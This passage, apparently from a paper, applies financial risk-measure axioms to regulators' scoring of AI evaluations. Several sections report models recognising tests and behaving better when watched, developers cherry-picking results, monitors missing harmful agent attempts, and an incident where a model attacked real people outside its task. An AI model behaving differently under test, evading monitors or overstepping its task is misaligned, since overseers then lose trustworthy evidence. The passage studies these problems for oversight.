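A defender of the scale can build it from choices between known chances. If an official finds serious harm for certain exactly as bad as a 40% chance of severe harm, serious harm has a loss of 0.4. This method gives no number for an official who considers severe harm beyond all comparison, but few officials would accept what that view requires, which is refusing any protection against serious harm that raised the chance of severe harm by one in a trillion.

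This reply justifies using expected loss, but not adding losses together. Suppose the official's answers give a loss of 0.1 for harm to one million people and 0.3 for harm to two million. If two systems each harm a different million people in the same state, the joint loss is 0.3, but the sum of the two losses is 0.2. Subadditivity limits only the score of the sum, so it puts no limit on the score of the joint loss, as with contagion between banks. Positive homogeneity has a similar problem, because halving the number of victims does not halve the loss. Self-consistency requires splitting a loss into layers that different parties could bear separately. Insurers can split a monetary loss this way, but nobody can bear part of a number that expresses how bad an official finds a disaster. Monotonicity, law invariance and risk aversion do not depend on adding losses in this way, so they still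 apply.

If officials can only rank harms from mild to severe, the case for the axioms is much weaker. ES gives B's report the higher score when serious harm is assigned a loss of 0.4, but A's when that loss is above about 0.49. VaR for the worst 10% is serious harm for A and no incident for B, whatever numbers we assign to those outcomes. VaR's violations of risk aversion and diversification would then matter less, because both axioms rely on averages of losses, but its insensitivity to the worst cases would still matter.

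A regulator who distrusts the scale can score only severe harm, because the probability of a single event doesn't depend on a scale. The event-wise worst case and the worst-evaluator rule then both give a score of 0.04, but this score leaves out serious harm.

### Splitting work between two systems

Splitting work evenly between two AI systems averages their losses only if harm is proportional to use. If half the use does less than half the harm, the actual loss is below the average, so by monotonicity the diversification axiom's conclusion still holds, and splitting is no worse than using only the worse system. That conclusion may fail if half the use does more than half the harm.

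When a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, whether splitting tasks between two systems makes the catastrophe more likely depends on where the failure comes from. Suppose system X fails at random once in 100,000 tasks and system Y three times in 100,000. Over 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one failure is 1.0% with X alone, 3.0% with Y alone and 2.0% with an even split. Splitting is safer than using Y alone, as the axiom requires.

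Now suppose that each system has an independent 2% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker will find however little the customer uses that system. The chance of catastrophe is 2% with one system and 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% with both, so splitting is worse than using either system alone. The joint loss is the higher of the two losses rather than their average. Because the higher loss never exceeds the sum of the two, subadditivity still limits a coherent score for the pair to at most the sum of the separate scores.

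Systems that interact cause a deeper problem, because their separate losses no longer determine the joint loss, and no axiom about X and Y can bound a harm that appears in neither evaluation. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They warn that errors which are acceptable in one system could compound across a network, and that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities that no single member has.

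Assessing the interacting systems together restores every axiom for the group as a whole, but there may be too many groups to assess. Ten systems form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, so evaluators would have to pick the combinations that customers are likely to use.

Interaction can also reduce harm. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that developers typically use one frontier agent to monitor another. If an agent attempts something harmful in 5% of deployments and the monitor independently misses 10% of attempts, harm occurs in 0.5% of deployments. If the attempts the monitor misses include all of this agent's, harm still occurs in 5% of deployments. A regulator can't tell from separate scores for the agent and the monitor which figure is closer to the truth.

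Even where harm is proportional to use, splitting may help less than a customer expects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. If two models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts at those correlations would leave 87% to 91% of a single model's error variance, compared with 50% if the errors were independent. Some of the correlation arises because an improbable event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, rather than from shared flaws, but the shared errors harm the customer either way. None of this contradicts the diversification axiom, which doesn't require splitting to reduce risk.

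### Copies of one model

Millions of customers may use copies of one model. These copies share their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so they all have the same flaws. This seems to violate the pooling axioms' premise of conditional independence.

The assumption covers shared flaws. Guo and colleagues cite Bruno de Finetti's theorem that the losses in an infinite sequence are independent and identically distributed given a common factor exactly when reordering them does not change their joint probabilities. Copies of an AI system that do interchangeable work meet that condition. The common factor can be a shared flaw, and copies that always fail together are the extreme case.

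In the following table, each copy has an 8% chance of a loss of 1. For the worst 10% of outcomes, a single copy therefore has an ES of 0.8 and a VaR of 0.

| What the copies share | ES of a very large pool | VaR of a very large pool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A flaw with probability 0.16 that makes each copy fail half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every failure | 0.8 | 0 |

In the last row, pooling doesn't improve the score, but the axiom holds because the score doesn't get worse. VaR also satisfies the axiom there, as does the chance of any loss, which stays at 8% for any number of copies. The pooling argument against these two measures therefore depends on copies failing at least partly for separate reasons. They probably do, since Angell and colleagues found rare harmful answers among thousands of answers to the same request. A regulator who doesn't know how much of the failure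 is shared still has reason to want a score that satisfies the axiom in every row.

Shared flaws also limit what we can conclude from a record of safe use. A million copies that run for a year without severe harm may provide little more than one piece of evidence if the conditions that would trigger a shared flaw never arose. Using models from several developers helps only partly, because Kim and colleagues found that such models' errors overlap.

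The pooling axioms don't apply when adding a copy makes the existing copies more dangerous. Hammond and colleagues include cascading security failures among the risks of systems with many agents. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of falling to an attacker, who can then take over all the others. The average loss is then either 0 or 1, and the chance of 1 is 1% for one copy, 9.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred, so every reasonable score gets worse as the pool grows. This doesn't contradict pooling monotonicity, because a copy in a pool of a hundred has a different loss from a copy on its own, but a regulator can't cite the axiom as reassurance about running more copies. Risk aversion and diversification don't depend on how copies fail, so a regulator can still apply them to the loss of the whole pool.

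### Tests that change what they measure

A bond's chance of default hardly depends on whether an analyst is studying it, although a downgrade can raise the issuer's borrowing costs and so make default more likely. AI models, however, can recognise a test while taking it. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

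A model can notice a test without changing its behavior. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A regulator needs both, because the property that matters for a score is *evaluation invariance*, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

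The available measurements are mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The previous version's rate barely changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

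*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares six models' safety decisions in evaluations and in similar real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose, correctly or not, shifted its results substantially. So tests can exaggerate a danger as well as hide it, and a regulator can't correct every result in the same direction.

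Such errors are hard for any combining rule to handle, because they can affect every evaluator at once. If a model behaves better whenever anyone tests it, both A's and B's probabilities of harm are too low, so the average, the median and the worst-evaluator rule all give results that are too low. Unanimity is also less convincing, since every evaluator might prefer system X to system Y merely because X is better at spotting tests. Under scenario-based law invariance, two systems with identical distributions in every report must get the same score, even if one of them behaves that way only during tests.

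The best reply is that a test result is not yet a probability measure. An evaluator's measure should describe the deployment, so the evaluator has to allow for test awareness before reporting it. Law invariance and unanimity are then reasonable again, but the evaluators have a harder job and may disagree about how to do it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from awareness of the test, and the same results would support different probabilities for deployment in each case.

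Bad behaviour in a test may be easier to interpret than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which the model attacked real people outside its assigned task. In reruns, the model often reasoned without good grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

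A regulator can also add a safety margin. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the European Union's Code of Practice asks developers to include margins that allow for the limits of their risk assessments. ES provides one kind of margin. Suppose B's probabilities of harm are too low by the same factor as in the cheating experiment, 34/7 or about 4.9. B's expected loss should then be 0.25, not 0.052. ES for the worst 20% allows any event to be up to five times as likely as reported. B's ES is 0.26, just enough to cover the error. Multiplying doesn't help with a harm that never appears in tests, because its reported probability of zero stays zero. The contamination rule handles such harms better because it adds a fixed amount to the probability of the worst state.

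An evaluator may decline to give any probability. According to the essay *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted whether it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. If a refusal is taken literally to mean that the evaluator knows nothing, it allows every probability measure, so the evaluator's worst case is 1. With A and B as the other evaluators, the worst-evaluator rule then gives 1 and the plain average gives 0.374. Leaving the third evaluator out gives 0.071 and 0.0615 instead, as if nobody had raised a doubt. None of the rating axioms settles what a refusal means, so a regulator needs to decide that in advance.

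Monitoring real use could replace some testing, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

### Choosing which results to publish

Developers can bias the evidence even when a model behaves the same everywhere. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, each of which fails 5% of the time, and tests each on 100 questions. The best-scoring version will fail about two questions on average, so the developer can release a model with an apparent failure rate of 2% without having made anything safer. Testing the chosen version on new questions would correct this.

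*Rating shopping* has the same effect in finance. An issuer asks several agencies what grade they would give, then pays for and publishes the most favourable one. If A and B both report to a developer who publishes only the lower expected loss, readers see 0.052 but not 0.071. The published figure is the minimum of the two, so it can violate diversification.

Guo and colleagues mention a related practice, ratings arbitrage, which the finance researchers John Hull and Alan White attributed to ratings based on default probability, not to those based on expected loss. A better rating criterion can reduce an issuer's gain from dividing a debt into parts, but it can't address ratings shopping, because the calculation doesn't include the missing report.

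AI evaluators don't always have an agency's financial reasons to please the companies they evaluate. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Anthropic therefore still had some influence over what the public read, as it did through its veto over METR's October review.

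A rule requiring developers to register every evaluation before it begins would help more than any axiom. Readers could then notice a missing report and suspect bad news, since a developer with a good report would want to publish it. If evaluators can't publish for legal or security reasons, the regulator should at least see all the reports. Monotonicity, risk aversion and diversification remain sensible conditions on how the regulator combines reports, but a score that satisfies all three can still be wrong if someone else chose which reports went into it.

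### Updating a cautious score

The last premise concerns ambiguity aversion itself. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who treats Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as letting sunk costs affect a decision or avoiding information. A regulator who uses the worst-evaluator rule for A and B can end up avoiding information in this way.

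Suppose the regulator can pay for only one emergency plan. Plan S would reduce the loss for serious harm from 0.4 to 0.2, and plan V would reduce the loss for severe harm from 1 to 0.6. The table gives expected losses before deployment and after news of an incident whose severity is not yet known.

| | A | B | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan S, before deployment | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
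| Plan V, before deployment | 0.067 | 0.036 | 0.067 |
| Plan S, after an incident | 0.215 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Plan V, after an incident | 0.335 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Before deployment, the regulator prefers plan S. After an incident, it prefers plan V, and if there is no incident, the two plans have the same outcome. This is *dynamic inconsistency*, since the regulator makes a choice it knows it would want to reverse in the only case where the choice matters. It would also rather choose now than wait for free information about whether an incident has occurred, because waiting would lead it to choose plan V. Evaluated before deployment, that scores 0.067, against 0.048 for committing to plan S.

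An averaging regulator avoids this. With equal weights and ordinary updating, plan S has the lower expected loss both before deployment (0.0455 versus 0.0515) and after an incident (0.303 versus 0.343).

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these seemingly unreasonable results come from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In the example, A's worries matter most before an incident because A thinks one is twice as likely, but B's matter most afterwards because B expects incidents to be worse. Someone who takes both reports seriously may have good reason to fear this shift. A regulator can plan for it by publishing its choice and committing to it, though after an incident it would have to defend a plan that looks worse on the latest figures.

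Another remedy is to enlarge the list of measures by pairing each evaluator's probability of an incident with each evaluator's view of how bad an incident would be. The highest expected loss is then 0.20 × 0.48 = 0.096 for plan S and 0.20 × 0.36 = 0.072 for plan V, so the regulator prefers plan V both before and after the news. But without either plan, the system now scores 0.20 × 0.52 = 0.104, compared with 0.071 under the worst-evaluator rule and 0.089 under the event-wise worst case. The remedy also works only for this kind of news. Other kinds would require more combinations, which could raise the score further.

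Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer a simpler explanation of Ellsberg's results. In ordinary life the other party can often manipulate the odds, so people learn to avoid unknown odds and then misapply the habit in experiments where nobody is cheating. This is a fair objection to using an urn as a model of all uncertainty. But the explanation supports caution in AI evaluations, where the habit would not be misapplied because developers can choose among versions, tests and reports.

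Their *Rejoinder* (2009) also grants that the founders of the ambiguity literature exposed weaknesses in the Bayesian method, which doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. The regulator who averages therefore has a consistent method but can't explain where the equal weights came from. *Decision theory under uncertainty* (Etner, Jeleva and Tallon, 2009) cites the exchange as an example of the field's "hot debates".

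Al-Najjar and Weinstein also complain that the theory has no useful notion of updating, which is harder to answer. There are too many updating rules, and they can give very different results. The table lists four answers to how likely severe harm is after an incident.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the evaluator who gave the incident the highest probability | A: 0.01/0.20 | 0.05 |
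| Average A and B, then update | 0.025/0.15 | 0.167 |
| Dempster–Shafer rule, applied to the event-wise worst case | 0.04/0.20 | 0.20 |
| Update each evaluator, then take the higher result | B: 0.04/0.10 | 0.40 |

The Dempster–Shafer rule divides the capacity of "severe harm" by the capacity of "any harm". It takes the first number from B and the second from A, so the result is hard to defend here as anyone's opinion. Keeping only A favors the evaluator who better anticipated the incident, but one incident is weak evidence for discarding B. Updating each evaluator's estimates separately is the most cautious choice, but it is also the rule that caused the reversal between the two emergency plans.

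A new evaluation can either be added to the list or used to revise the reports already there. Under the worst-evaluator rule, adding a report can never lower the score. If a third evaluator expected a loss of only 0.03, the score would stay at 0.071. Adding is therefore a poor way to treat a later report from the same evaluator. METR's summary on Mythos 5.2 reflects what METR knew on 23 September from limited access, and it refers readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information. A regulator should replace the earlier view with the later one.

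Updating each evaluator separately can also leave a discredited estimate in use. Suppose evaluators A and B put the chance of severe harm in each deployment at 0.01 and 0.04, and never revise these figures. B's figure then stays in the calculation even after 500 independent deployments without severe harm, although B would have given that record a chance of about one in a billion. The regulator could drop any evaluator who gave the record less than a tenth of the highest probability that any evaluator gave it. This rule would drop B after 75 deployments without severe harm. The threshold of a tenth is arbitrary, and the deployments must be real, because a model that recognised 75 tests could get the more worried evaluator dropped by behaving well in all of them.

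The rating axioms still apply at a single date, because monotonicity, risk aversion, pooling and diversification each compare losses under the measures that the regulator holds at the time. Only consistency between dates is lost, and giving up ambiguity aversion isn't enough to restore it. In the earlier example of an event with a 10% chance, ES for the worst 10% was lower for a 40% chance of the worst loss within the event than for a certain loss of 0.5 within it. Once the event has happened, ES is 1 for the gamble and 0.5 for the certain loss, so the ranking reverses even though there is only one probability measure. A regulator who insists on consistency over time must therefore give up ES along with the worst-evaluator rule, and use the expected value of the loss, or of some function of it, under a single measure.
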